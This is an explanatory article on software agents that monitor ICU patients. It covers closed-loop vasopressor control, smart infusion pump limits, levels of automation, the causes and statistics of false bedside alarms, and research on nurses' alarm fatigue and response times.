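# AI agents that monitor intensive care patients: alarms, automatic infusion pumps and the limits of autonomy

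## Monitors, infusion pumps and how much an agent may do

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose circulation, breathing or other vital functions have failed or may soon fail. Staff measure these functions continuously and support them with machines and with drugs that run into a vein around the clock. Most of the equipment is digital, but a nurse reads the blood pressure from the monitor and sets the pump that delivers the drug. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, call this the current clinical standard and blame it for delays, errors and pressures above or below the goal.

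A watcher agent is software that takes over some of the work of watching a patient. It repeatedly assesses the patient's data without being asked, then alerts staff, recommends a treatment or carries one out. Some watcher agents use machine learning, while others use control formulas that also run air conditioning and cruise control. The method matters less to the patient than how much the software may do before a person has to agree.

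### One bed

A 70 kg man has septic shock, in which a severe infection widens the blood vessels and blood pressure drops. Electrodes on his chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A pulse oximeter clipped to his finger shines light through the tissue to estimate how much oxygen his blood carries. An arterial line, a thin catheter placed in an artery, often at the wrist, measures his blood pressure with every heartbeat. Fluid in the line carries the pressure wave to a transducer, which turns it into an electrical signal.

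*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) compares the arterial line with less invasive ways to measure blood pressure. An arm cuff measures pressure only when it inflates, so it can miss a drop between readings. A finger cuff reads continuously but loses accuracy when the patient moves or when the vessels in the finger narrow, and vasopressors narrow blood vessels. The arterial line also has faults (a transducer at the wrong height shifts every reading), but Felippe and colleagues judge them easier to spot.

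When a patient is in shock, staff follow mean arterial pressure (MAP) most closely. MAP is the average blood pressure over a whole heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The heart spends more time relaxing than contracting, so MAP is closer to the lower number in a blood pressure reading. A reading of 90 over 50, for example, gives a MAP of about 63. Guidelines for septic shock start with a target of 65 and allow a few points either side because nobody can hold it exactly. Sriram and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no survival benefit from targets above 70 in patients on pressure-raising drugs, and an association with more heart rhythm disturbances.

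The monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses an upper or lower limit. Nurses adjust these limits to each patient, which can be difficult. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, gave 30 ICU nurses a simulated patient and the type of monitor they used at work. Twenty-seven could change a blood pressure limit to suit the patient, but only 15 could set the lower mean arterial pressure limit for the arm cuff to 65, and only nine could check which pressure reading had set off an alarm. The nurses were tested on camera rather than during a normal shift, and 25 of them had had no training on the monitors in the previous two months. Even so, the results suggest that the limits set on a patient's monitor may not be the ones the nurse intended.

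That nurse usually has one or two patients. With two, any minute at one bed is a minute away from the other.

### A drug that wears off in minutes

A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, and norepinephrine is the usual one in intensive care. It acts quickly, which makes it useful but also demanding to manage. According to the prescribing information for one ready-mixed version, WG Critical Care's *Norepinephrine Bitartrate in Sodium Chloride Injection*, the effect on pressure reaches a steady level within five minutes of starting the infusion and stops one to two minutes after the infusion ends. Because the body holds no reserve of the drug, the pressure can collapse before anyone has found the cause if the bag runs dry or a tube kinks. Too much of the drug causes severe hypertension and can reduce the heart's output, and prolonged or high doses have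 led to gangrene of the extremities.

Staff are therefore instructed to start at 8 to 12 micrograms per minute and check the blood pressure every two minutes until it reaches the goal, then every five minutes for as long as the infusion runs. Checking every five minutes means 144 checks in a twelve-hour shift. The typical maintenance dose is only 2 to 4 micrograms per minute, so someone has to lower the rate after the start. Meanwhile, sedation lowers the patient's blood pressure, pain raises it, and the infection gets better or worse.

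Manual adjustment is slow even when the orders are precise. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which ICU nurses were told to change the norepinephrine dose by 2 to 5 micrograms per minute every one to two minutes, and still took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal. *Blood pressure variability in surgical and intensive care patients* (2019) reports on 3,623 patients on vasopressors, 1,093 of them in intensive care. They spent 48.8% of treatment time with a MAP between 60 and 80, 40% above 80 and 11.2% below 60. The analysts chose these bands, so a patient whose doctor wanted a MAP of 85 would count as too high even when the treatment was going to plan. The 40% is therefore weak evidence of poor control. The 11.2% is stronger evidence, since few doctors would aim for a MAP under 60 in a patient on a vasopressor.

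### What a smart pump checks

An infusion pump pushes fluid into the vein at a rate that somebody has programmed. If a bag holds 16 micrograms of norepinephrine per millilitre and the nurse wants 8 micrograms per minute, the pump has to run at 30 millilitres per hour. The pump may also sound alarms of its own, for instance when, as FDA's *Infusion Pumps* describes, it detects air or a blockage in the tubing. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.)

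The glossary of FDA's *Infusion Pump* pages defines a smart pump as one with error-prevention software that alerts the operator to a setting outside pre-configured limits. The hospital stores these limits in a drug library. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, distinguish two main kinds: hard limits, which stop the nurse from running the infusion as entered, and soft limits, which produce a warning that the nurse can dismiss. Another dismissible warning appears when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a preset percentage.

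Hard limits do catch gross errors. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pumps in five ICUs in Bogotá blocked norepinephrine entries 270 times in a year. The limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked entries ranged from 0.9 to 280, which is 350 times the limit. But for a 70 kg man the limit is 56 micrograms per minute, so if someone entered 40 instead of 4, the pump would not block it, and catching the error would depend on a warning that staff can dismiss. About a third of all infusions in those units ran in the pump's basic mode, outside the drug library, with no dose check. That was the first year of the monitoring platform, and in the 90 institutions that Souza and colleagues studied, 96% of infusions used the library.

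In those institutions, staff overrode 96.4% of the warnings that they could override. Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, employs everyone who wrote that study. The data end in 2020 and cover whole hospitals, not just ICUs. Many of the overrides were probably right, because drugs that need frequent and sometimes large rate changes will trigger rate-change warnings even during good care. The records do not show which warnings deserved attention.

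This check does not take the patient's condition into account. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues point out that smart pumps cannot detect a clinical change or an accidental change in the drug's concentration. If someone hangs a bag of 64 micrograms per millilitre on a pump programmed for 16, the patient receives four times the dose and the display looks normal. With the right bag, the pump will deliver 6 micrograms per minute whether the patient's MAP is 58 or 95, because it can check the rate a person chose but cannot choose a better one.

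A closed-loop controller has that means. It measures a variable, compares it with a target and changes the dose without a fresh instruction each time. (Hospitals also speak of "closed loop" medication management when they link prescriptions, barcodes and pumps electronically. That is a different thing, because the linked system does not adjust the dose to a measurement from the patient.)

### Five levels of autonomy

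Suppose the man with septic shock is receiving 6 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, and his doctor has set a target MAP of 70. His MAP then falls from 70 to 58 while his nurse is with another patient. What happens next depends on how much the software is allowed to do.

1. Alert only. The software sends an alarm to the nurse, who comes to the bed, looks at the patient and the pressure wave, decides whether the fall is real, and works out what to do about it.
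2. Recommend. The alert arrives with a proposal, such as raising norepinephrine to 8 micrograms per minute. The nurse can accept or ignore it, and still programs the pump by hand.
3. Act after confirmation. The software prepares the new rate on the pump and waits. One press from the nurse starts it. Without that press the infusion stays at 6.
4. Act within set limits. The software raises the rate by itself, step by step, until MAP is back near 70. It cannot go beyond a ceiling that staff have fixed, say 15 micrograms per minute, and it calls the nurse if it reaches the ceiling or loses the pressure signal.
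5. Choose the treatment goal or drug. The software may conclude that this patient needs a MAP of 75, or that he needs fluid or a second vasopressor instead of more norepinephrine, and start the change.

This ladder summarises the graded designs in the closed-loop literature and is not an official scale. Felippe and colleagues describe a range from advisory systems, through designs that need a clinician's confirmation, to controllers with high autonomy and an emergency override. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses the phrase "level of automation" for how much a user takes part when a device senses, processes and executes a therapeutic decision. One product can operate at several levels. For example, a controller that works at level four drops to level one when it reaches its ceiling and can only alert staff.

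At level three, a person approves every dose. Felippe and colleagues argue that this confirmation can bring back the delay and workload that automation was supposed to remove. In the example, the nurse at the other bed must either walk over before pressing the button, which saves little time, or approve a change for a patient who is out of sight, which puts a human approval on record with little judgement behind it.

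The step from level four to level five differs in kind from the earlier ones because the software now sets the objective as well as pursuing it. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* describes an automated machine as one that alters its own function without direct input from the user, but in pursuit of an objective the user has defined. Level four fits that description, and *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials, with 215 patients in all, that compared automatic vasopressor control with manual adjustment. The FDA asks manufacturers to declare whether a device will set its own objective.

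Choosing the right target can matter more than how accurately a machine pursues it. If the man's pressure fell because he is bleeding, a level-four controller would give more norepinephrine and might well restore a MAP of 70. But according to the drug's prescribing information, a patient who has lost too much fluid can have poor blood flow to the organs despite a "normal" pressure, and staff should correct the loss first. Sriram and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested automatic norepinephrine in a pig that was probably in shock from blood loss, which is better treated with a transfusion. The controller kept infusing the drug and held MAP on target for an average of 56.9% of the time.

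### More alarms or fewer human checks

Alarms at these beds can be false or nonactionable. A false alarm signals an event that did not happen, such as a cardiac arrest when an ECG electrode has come loose. A nonactionable alarm needs no response from staff. It may be false, or it may be true but unimportant, as when MAP dips to 64 for a few seconds while two nurses turn the patient. ICU nurses already face about 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to a figure that Sowan and colleagues cite. A watcher agent at level one adds its own alerts to the same nurse's load unless it replaces other alarms.

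An agent that acts can reduce the staff's workload. The FDA lists this among the possible benefits of closed-loop devices, since staff no longer make simple readjustments and can attend to other parts of the patient's care. But a nurse who makes these readjustments also checks the measurement. A faulty reading that sends a nurse to the bedside unnecessarily at level one can lead to a wrong dose at level four. For example, if the transducer slips below the heart, the monitor shows a pressure that is too high, and a controller would reduce the norepinephrine of a patient who needed it. Sriram and colleagues write that human operators are often the only safeguard against this kind of error today, because they may notice that the number does not match the patient's condition.

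People miss such errors too. Sriram and colleagues cite an anaesthesia incident database that recorded 27 failures of arterial pressure equipment. Six came from a transducer at the wrong height, and in one of these cases low pressure went unrecognised and several of the patient's organs failed. Staff catch some bad readings but not all, so an automatic system could remove the human check and still leave patients safer, provided that something else catches those readings.

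A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a level-four norepinephrine controller, it would have to cover the pressure signal, the dose ceiling, the state the pump enters after a fault, and the time a nurse needs to take over. The argument applies only to the stated use and setting. Evidence from patients who had an arterial line and a nurse at the bedside in the hours after surgery would not by itself support using the same software for a patient in septic shock whose pressure is measured with an arm cuff and whose nurse is in another room.

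## How bedside alarms arise and why most are false

Every alarm at the bed of the man with septic shock starts as a continuous signal, such as the voltage between two ECG electrodes or the pressure in the arterial line. Software in the monitor finds the heartbeats in that signal, works out a rate or a rhythm, and compares the result with a rule. An error in an early step carries through to the alarm. For example, if a loose electrode hides the heartbeats, the software will apply its rule for cardiac arrest even though the heart is beating normally.

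### From waveform to alarm

The software searches the ECG for the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears each time the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) contract. The time between spikes gives the heart rate. Threshold alarms sound when a measurement such as heart rate stays outside its limits for a few seconds, whatever the cause. A patient whose MAP hovers around a lower limit of 65 mmHg can set off the same alarm many times an hour without getting worse.

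Arrhythmia alarms respond to a pattern of beats. In asystole, the heart has no electrical beats, and the monitor infers this from several seconds without a QRS complex. In ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats starts in the ventricles instead of at the heart's natural pacemaker. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump no blood, and the trace shows coarse waves with no QRS complexes.

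Technical alarms concern the equipment, but they can matter to the patient. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes an example from the monitors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A noisy ECG first produced a silent "Artifact" message. If the noise continued, the monitor gave an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm and stopped detecting arrhythmias, including lethal ones.

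Those monitors had four priority levels for alarms about the patient. A crisis alarm gave three beeps repeatedly, a warning two beeps and an advisory one, while a message appeared only as text. The hospital could change the priority level of many alarms. Alarms for asystole and ventricular fibrillation were latching, meaning they kept sounding until someone silenced them, even if a patient brushing his teeth had triggered them.

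Delaying an alarm gives a brief change time to correct itself. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 clinical alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which a delay of 15 seconds instead of 5 could have cut alarms by 70%, though it did not measure how the longer delay would have affected patients. Cardiac arrhythmias leave little time for delay. According to *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), the instructions for a programming competition, the US standard for cardiac monitors requires an alarm within ten seconds of the start of the event.

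### One month at UCSF

The historical benchmark for ICU alarms is a study by Drew and colleagues, who stored every waveform, alarm and alarm setting from 77 beds in five adult ICUs throughout March 2013. The study included all 461 patients. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for arrhythmias, 612,927 for measurements outside their limits and 791,632 for technical problems. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound.

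Drew and colleagues report this as 187 audible alarms per bed per day, which counts only occupied beds. The units held 65.9 patients on an average day, or about 2,043 occupied bed-days over the 31 days. Counting all 77 beds would lower the figure to 160. A calculation from the 48,173 hours of actual monitoring gives a figure close to the reported one, 190 per patient per day.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six arrhythmias that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm. They examined all seven ECG leads (a lead is one electrical view of the heart, calculated from a set of electrodes), along with the arterial pressure and pulse oximeter waves when these were available. They counted an asystole alarm as false if, for instance, the arterial pressure had not fallen or any lead showed a QRS complex. Two people separately rated a sample of 300 alarms and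 agreed on 95% of them.

| Alarm | Trigger | Alarms | True | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No QRS complex for about 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves without QRS complexes | 158 | 107 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row, 100 per minute or faster | 3,861 | 502 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats, 50 to 100 per minute | 4,361 | 224 | 94.8% |
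| Pause | No QRS complex for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats in a row, 50 per minute or slower | 1,260 | 40 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 1,405 | 88.8% |

The overall figure of 88.8% depends heavily on one patient, who produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The hospital's settings also contributed. On the manufacturer's default settings, accelerated ventricular rhythm and pause produce only a text message, but UCSF had made both audible. These two alarm types account for just over half of the alarms in the table.

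A true alarm did not necessarily call for treatment. Of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Counting false alarms as well, but still excluding that patient's 334, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled an episode long enough to treat. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with orders not to resuscitate. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have produced far fewer alarms but delayed the response to all 12 emergencies. Drew and colleagues suggest waiting ten seconds instead, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept the ones that their hospital's heart rhythm specialist wanted documented.

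True alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm seem to have been even less useful. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (Hu, 2019) reports that UCSF researchers later searched the patients' charts and found no record of any response to these alarms. A nurse might have checked the patient without writing it down, but treatment would normally leave a record.

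### What set the alarms off

Only about 9% of the false arrhythmia alarms came with a poor ECG signal, so poor electrical contact explains few of them. In most cases the software misread a usable signal. The patient with 5,725 alarms had QRS complexes that were small in the limb leads but large enough to detect in the chest lead. Across all patients, 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms occurred while at least one lead showed visible QRS complexes. Monitors ignore small spikes because they might otherwise count smaller waves from the upper chambers as heartbeats during a real standstill of the ventricles. The US standard sets the minimum threshold at 0.15 millivolts, but Drew and colleagues note that manufacturers choose higher ones, such as 0.5.

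Wide QRS complexes caused a different error. They are typical of beats that start in the ventricles, but they also occur when one of the heart's conduction pathways is blocked or when a pacemaker drives the ventricles. The monitors had a mode for pacemaker patients, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them.

Movement could also make six leads appear to show a dangerous rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, so a nurse checking it after an alarm might have seen apparent ventricular tachycardia on both.

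Many other alarms were accurate but pointless. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, but the upper alarm limit stayed at the hospital's default of 130. The monitor generated 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate and 15,296 for atrial fibrillation, a combined 211 an hour for six days. Premature ventricular beats set off another 854,901 alarms, nearly all silent. Monitors detect these beats because doctors treated them with drugs until a 1989 trial found more deaths on the drugs than on placebo.

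The UCSF monitors ran an algorithm from 2003. In *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (2015), Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues ran a 2012 version on the same recordings and got 66% fewer false alarms without losing true events. They all worked for GE, which made both versions. They also excluded 24 patients whose false alarms they attributed to settings or to the patient's condition, and who accounted for 81.3% of the false alarms. The 66% reduction therefore applies only to the other patients, who had about a fifth of the false alarms. The reduction fell to 18% when the comparison used the old algorithm's high-sensitivity mode for ten patients with small QRS complexes.

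Alarms are still frequent in newer counts. In *Towards a Quieter ICU*, van Kekem (2025) counted 635,717 audible alarms over 2,261 patient-days at the ICU of Leiden University Medical Center, or about 281 per patient per day. Technical alarms made up 56% and the most urgent "red" alarms 1.9%. This count is not evidence that alarms have increased since 2013, because it left out stays of under 24 hours, so its patients were sicker than average for the unit, and because hospitals differ in which alarms they let sound. Van Kekem cites another count of 152.5 alarms per bed per day, of which only 3% were technical.

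Van Kekem also classed 88.7% of 51,742 alarms for oxygen saturation as nonactionable. An alarm counted as actionable if staff increased the patient's oxygen or breathing support within 30 minutes. That rule excludes alarms that lead a nurse to clear the patient's airway without changing any settings, and it includes alarms that happened to precede a planned increase in support. The percentage is therefore a rough estimate, though it falls within the 72% to 99% that *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives for earlier studies.

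### The arithmetic of rare events

Better software helps less than one might expect because the events it is meant to detect are so rare. Suppose a detector checks the ECG in ten-second windows. It catches 99% of real events (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 99.9% of uneventful windows (its specificity). If it checks 10,000 windows and only one contains a real event, it will probably catch that event but also raise about ten false alarms.

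- Real events caught: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- Share of alarms that are true: 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

This last figure, the positive predictive value, reflects what a nurse experiences. A day has 8,640 ten-second windows, so the 10,000 windows cover about 28 hours at one bed. A detector that is wrong once in a thousand checks produces eight or nine false alarms a day at that bed. Six such detectors would produce about 50.

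Raising the sensitivity to 100% would leave the positive predictive value at 9%. For half the alarms to be true, the specificity would have to reach about 99.99%, or one false alarm in 10,000 windows. The UCSF monitors came close, with a specificity of 99.98%, yet 87% of their ventricular tachycardia alarms were false. They gave 3,352 false ventricular tachycardia alarms in 48,173 hours of monitoring, or about one in every 5,200 of the 17.3 million ten-second windows.

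The calculation treats every window as equally likely to produce a false alarm. In practice, false alarms cluster in particular patients, because a cause such as small QRS complexes persists from one window to the next. Fixing the settings for a few patients can therefore remove many alarms.

Designers could reduce false alarms by accepting lower sensitivity, but a missed cardiac arrest is much worse than a needless beep, so they favour sensitivity. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, argue that highly sensitive alarms always come with many false ones, and that further progress needs a different strategy.

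Positive predictive value also depends on what a detector is set to detect. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compared a wireless ECG patch with standard monitoring. Among high-priority alarms, 8 of 20 were false with standard monitoring (40%), against 1 of 365 with the patch (0.3%). The patch produced fewer false alarms, but most of the difference between the percentages comes from its 361 true alarms for a very fast heartbeat in an otherwise normal rhythm. Each system had only three true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, the rhythm that causes the most trouble, which is too few to compare the systems on it.

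### Checking one signal against another

A nurse who hears an asystole alarm can look at the arterial pressure wave. If it still shows a regular pulse, the heart is beating and the fault lies in the ECG. Software can make the same check. If the check rejected 90% of the false alarms in the example above and kept 99% of the true ones, the ten false alarms would fall to one, and the positive predictive value would rise from 9% to about 50%.

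Checking one signal against another works only if the two do not fail together. Many monitors estimate breathing from the ECG electrodes, so movement that disturbs the ECG also disturbs the breathing trace. In one of the UCSF false alarms, the same movement produced both an apparent ventricular tachycardia and a respiratory rate of 162. The arterial line and the pulse oximeter are better checks on the ECG because they have their own sensors.

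Clifford, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, describe an early algorithm for suppressing false ECG alarms. When an alarm went off, the algorithm took the matching 20-second stretch of the arterial pressure wave and scored how normal it looked. If the score was high and the pulse rate contradicted the alarm, the algorithm suppressed it. They developed and tested the method on 5,386 alarms from 447 patients. It removed 93.5% of false alarms for asystole, 81.0% for an extremely slow heart rate, 63.7% for an extremely fast one and 58.2% for ventricular fibrillation, without losing any true alarms of these types.

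The method did worse on ventricular tachycardia, removing only 33.0% of the false alarms and losing some true ones, because the heart can sometimes keep up a normal-looking pressure wave during this rhythm. A pulse, which is good evidence against asystole, is therefore much weaker evidence against ventricular tachycardia.

Clifford and colleagues give the overall false alarm rate as 42.7% before suppression and 17.2% after, but the second figure is a share of all the original alarms, including the suppressed ones. Of the alarms that would still have sounded, about 23% would have been false, and for asystole more than a third. The method also needs an arterial line, which they estimate about two-thirds of ICU patients have. At UCSF, an arterial pressure wave was available for only 28% of the arrhythmia alarms, while a pulse oximeter wave was available for 96%.

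The 2015 competition measured the trade-off between suppressing false alarms and missing real emergencies. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias from four hospitals and kept 500 hidden for testing. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse wave, and the scoring formula penalized suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through. Thirty-eight teams took part. Using only the data available when the alarm sounded, the winning program suppressed 88% of the false alarms in the test set (about 300) and 8% of the true ones (about 13).

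Some programs did better with another 30 seconds of data. The best of these rejected 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. But to use those 30 seconds, a monitor would have to delay the alarm for three times as long as the standard allows, or sound it first and cancel it afterwards. Clifford and colleagues suggest reconsidering the standard. Hu considers it unacceptable to suppress any critical alarm, and the winning programs suppressed some.

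Ventricular tachycardia was again the hardest category, and it has since been given its own benchmark. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (2025) describes the VTaC dataset, which contains 5,037 of these alarms, 3,596 of them false. The system in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer the decision. It suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones. For every 1,000 alarms, about 710 of them false, that would remove roughly 530 false alarms and four true ones, and nearly 40% of the remaining alarms would still be false.

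Syed and Yasaei also offer a statistical guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the suppressed alarms are genuine. At that 5% limit, the system would silence about 28 genuine alarms in every 1,000 alarms, or nearly one in ten of the genuine ones. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but alarms from the same recording are not. The test used stored data, so it does not show what happens when such a system silences alarms on a ward. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (2026) still describes suppressing false bedside ECG alarms as an open benchmark.

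Cross-checking can show whether an event happened, but not whether anyone needs to respond. Van de Ruit (2025), in *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, tried to train software to judge whether a response was needed, using heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen saturation from 26 children in Rotterdam. The best model did no better than chance. The dataset was small, and van de Ruit labelled the alarms in hindsight, based on the treatment staff had given, small deviations in the signal and the timing of changes in other measurements. The model also had no information about the child's illness or treatment, which a nurse would use to decide whether a brief fall in oxygen needs attention.

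## How frequent alarms affect staff, and what reduces them

Most alarms in an intensive care unit need no response, and nurses know this. As a result, they can become slower to respond to later alarms, or stop responding at all, which is called alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, drawing on the international standard for medical alarms, describes it as a desensitisation of staff that goes with delayed, inadequate or absent responses. That description combines a cause, desensitisation, with its effect on responses. Researchers can time responses with a camera, but they cannot see desensitisation, and a late response can have other causes that call for different remedies.

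### Why a nurse may not come

Suppose the blood pressure alarm sounds for the man with septic shock while his nurse is with another patient, and nobody comes for ten minutes.

One explanation is desensitisation, in which months of alarms dull a nurse's reaction until the sound no longer registers or no longer feels urgent. If so, the nurse would be slow to answer real emergencies as well as false alarms, because the reaction to the sound itself has weakened.

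A nurse who discounts an alarm hears it but judges from experience that it is probably unimportant. Bach (2018) describes a tendency for people to answer alarms about as often as they believe them to be true. They answer around 90% of alarms if the system is right 90% of the time, and around 10% if it is right 10% of the time. A nurse who picked that 10% at random would miss nine out of ten real emergencies. Discounting is much safer if the nurse has another way to tell which alarms are real, such as the type of alarm or the patient's condition.

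The nurse, however attentive, may also not have heard the alarm. *Re-Sounding Alarms* explains how one sound can mask another, making it inaudible, especially if the two are alike in pitch, rhythm or timbre. In operating rooms and intensive care units, other alarms and even a ringing telephone have masked urgent alarms.

Nurses may also miss alarms because they don't have time to check them. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients hears about 187 in a twelve-hour shift, or roughly one every four minutes. Checking each for one minute would take more than three hours.

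### Filming the response

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, examined whether unnecessary alarms slow nurses down. The researchers put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, half in the paediatric ICU and half on a general ward, for 210 hours in all. Reviewers watched the recordings and counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. By that standard, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' conditions in the ICU and 99.0% of those on the ward were nonactionable.

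In the ICU, about 95% of the heart rate alarms correctly described the patient, but only 1% were actionable, compared with 39% of the oxygen saturation alarms. A nurse who had learned this would have good reason to treat the two alarms differently.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

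| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | ICU: median response | ICU: 75% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The ICU medians rise tenfold, though the last one is based on only 27 alarms. A statistical model that used the whole distribution gave a smaller rise, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was lowest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses there seem to have still answered some alarms promptly and left others until their next visit to the room, rather than responding more slowly to all alarms.

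Bonafide and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with alarm fatigue. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was. They sought out nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, and they filmed only on weekdays during the day. Nearly all the alarms they timed were for measurements outside set limits. Among 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions, only five were for critical arrhythmias, and all five were false, so the study provides almost no evidence of how fast nurses respond to an apparent cardiac arrest. The message on the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse could not tell from it what the alarm was about.

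The same group then ran a larger study, with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and this time adjusted for other factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a news report on the results, nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time, but several other factors did. The adjusted median response time was 1.2 minutes for lethal arrhythmia alarms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. It was 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes if not. Nurses with less than a year of experience took 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for more experienced nurses.

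This is better evidence for discounting than for desensitisation. A nurse whose reaction to sound had dulled would not respond faster to an arrhythmia alarm, or to a child who had needed help earlier in the day. Nurses were also faster when no family member was in the room (6.3 minutes against 11.7), perhaps because a parent at the bedside can call for help. The difference between new and experienced nurses fits either explanation, since both take time to develop. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that responses became a little slower with every hour of the shift, which desensitisation or ordinary tiredness would explain well.

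Nurses with fewer patients also responded to alarms faster, taking 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. Some of that difference may be due to how ill the patients were, since hospitals tend to give a nurse only one patient when that patient is very ill.

Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, the most reassuring figure in the hospital's summary. The hospital concludes that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. But only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and some of those must have sounded while the nurse was already in the room. The figure may also be partly circular. If a nurse arrives quickly and clears a child's airway, the alarm counts as actionable because it led to treatment, but if the nurse arrives ten minutes later and the child has recovered without help, the same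 alarm may count as nonactionable.

The larger study took place on a medical unit, not in intensive care. This group has therefore done no properly adjusted follow-up of the ICU half of the earlier study, where the association looked strongest.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed in a Dutch intensive care unit where each newborn has a private room, for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. They recorded 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants over about 99 days of monitoring. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. The median alarm lasted ten seconds for low oxygen and six for a slow heartbeat, so most were over before anyone could have walked to the room. Longer alarms were more likely to bring a nurse.

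Nurses in this unit carried handheld devices that showed what each alarm was for. Their odds of responding to a slow heartbeat were 1.47 times their odds of responding to low oxygen, while the odds for a ventilator alarm were about a third as high. They also responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness. The number of alarms an infant had was a poor predictor of the nurses' response. When an alarm sounded with no nurse present, staff came within 90 seconds about 10% of the time for the infant with the fewest alarms (75 in all) and about 28% of the time for an infant with 1,284. If frequent alarms had desensitised the nurses, they would be expected to respond less often to the infant with more alarms, though ten infants are too few to rule out an effect of alarm numbers. In a questionnaire, the unit's nurses did not report getting more alarms than they could handle.

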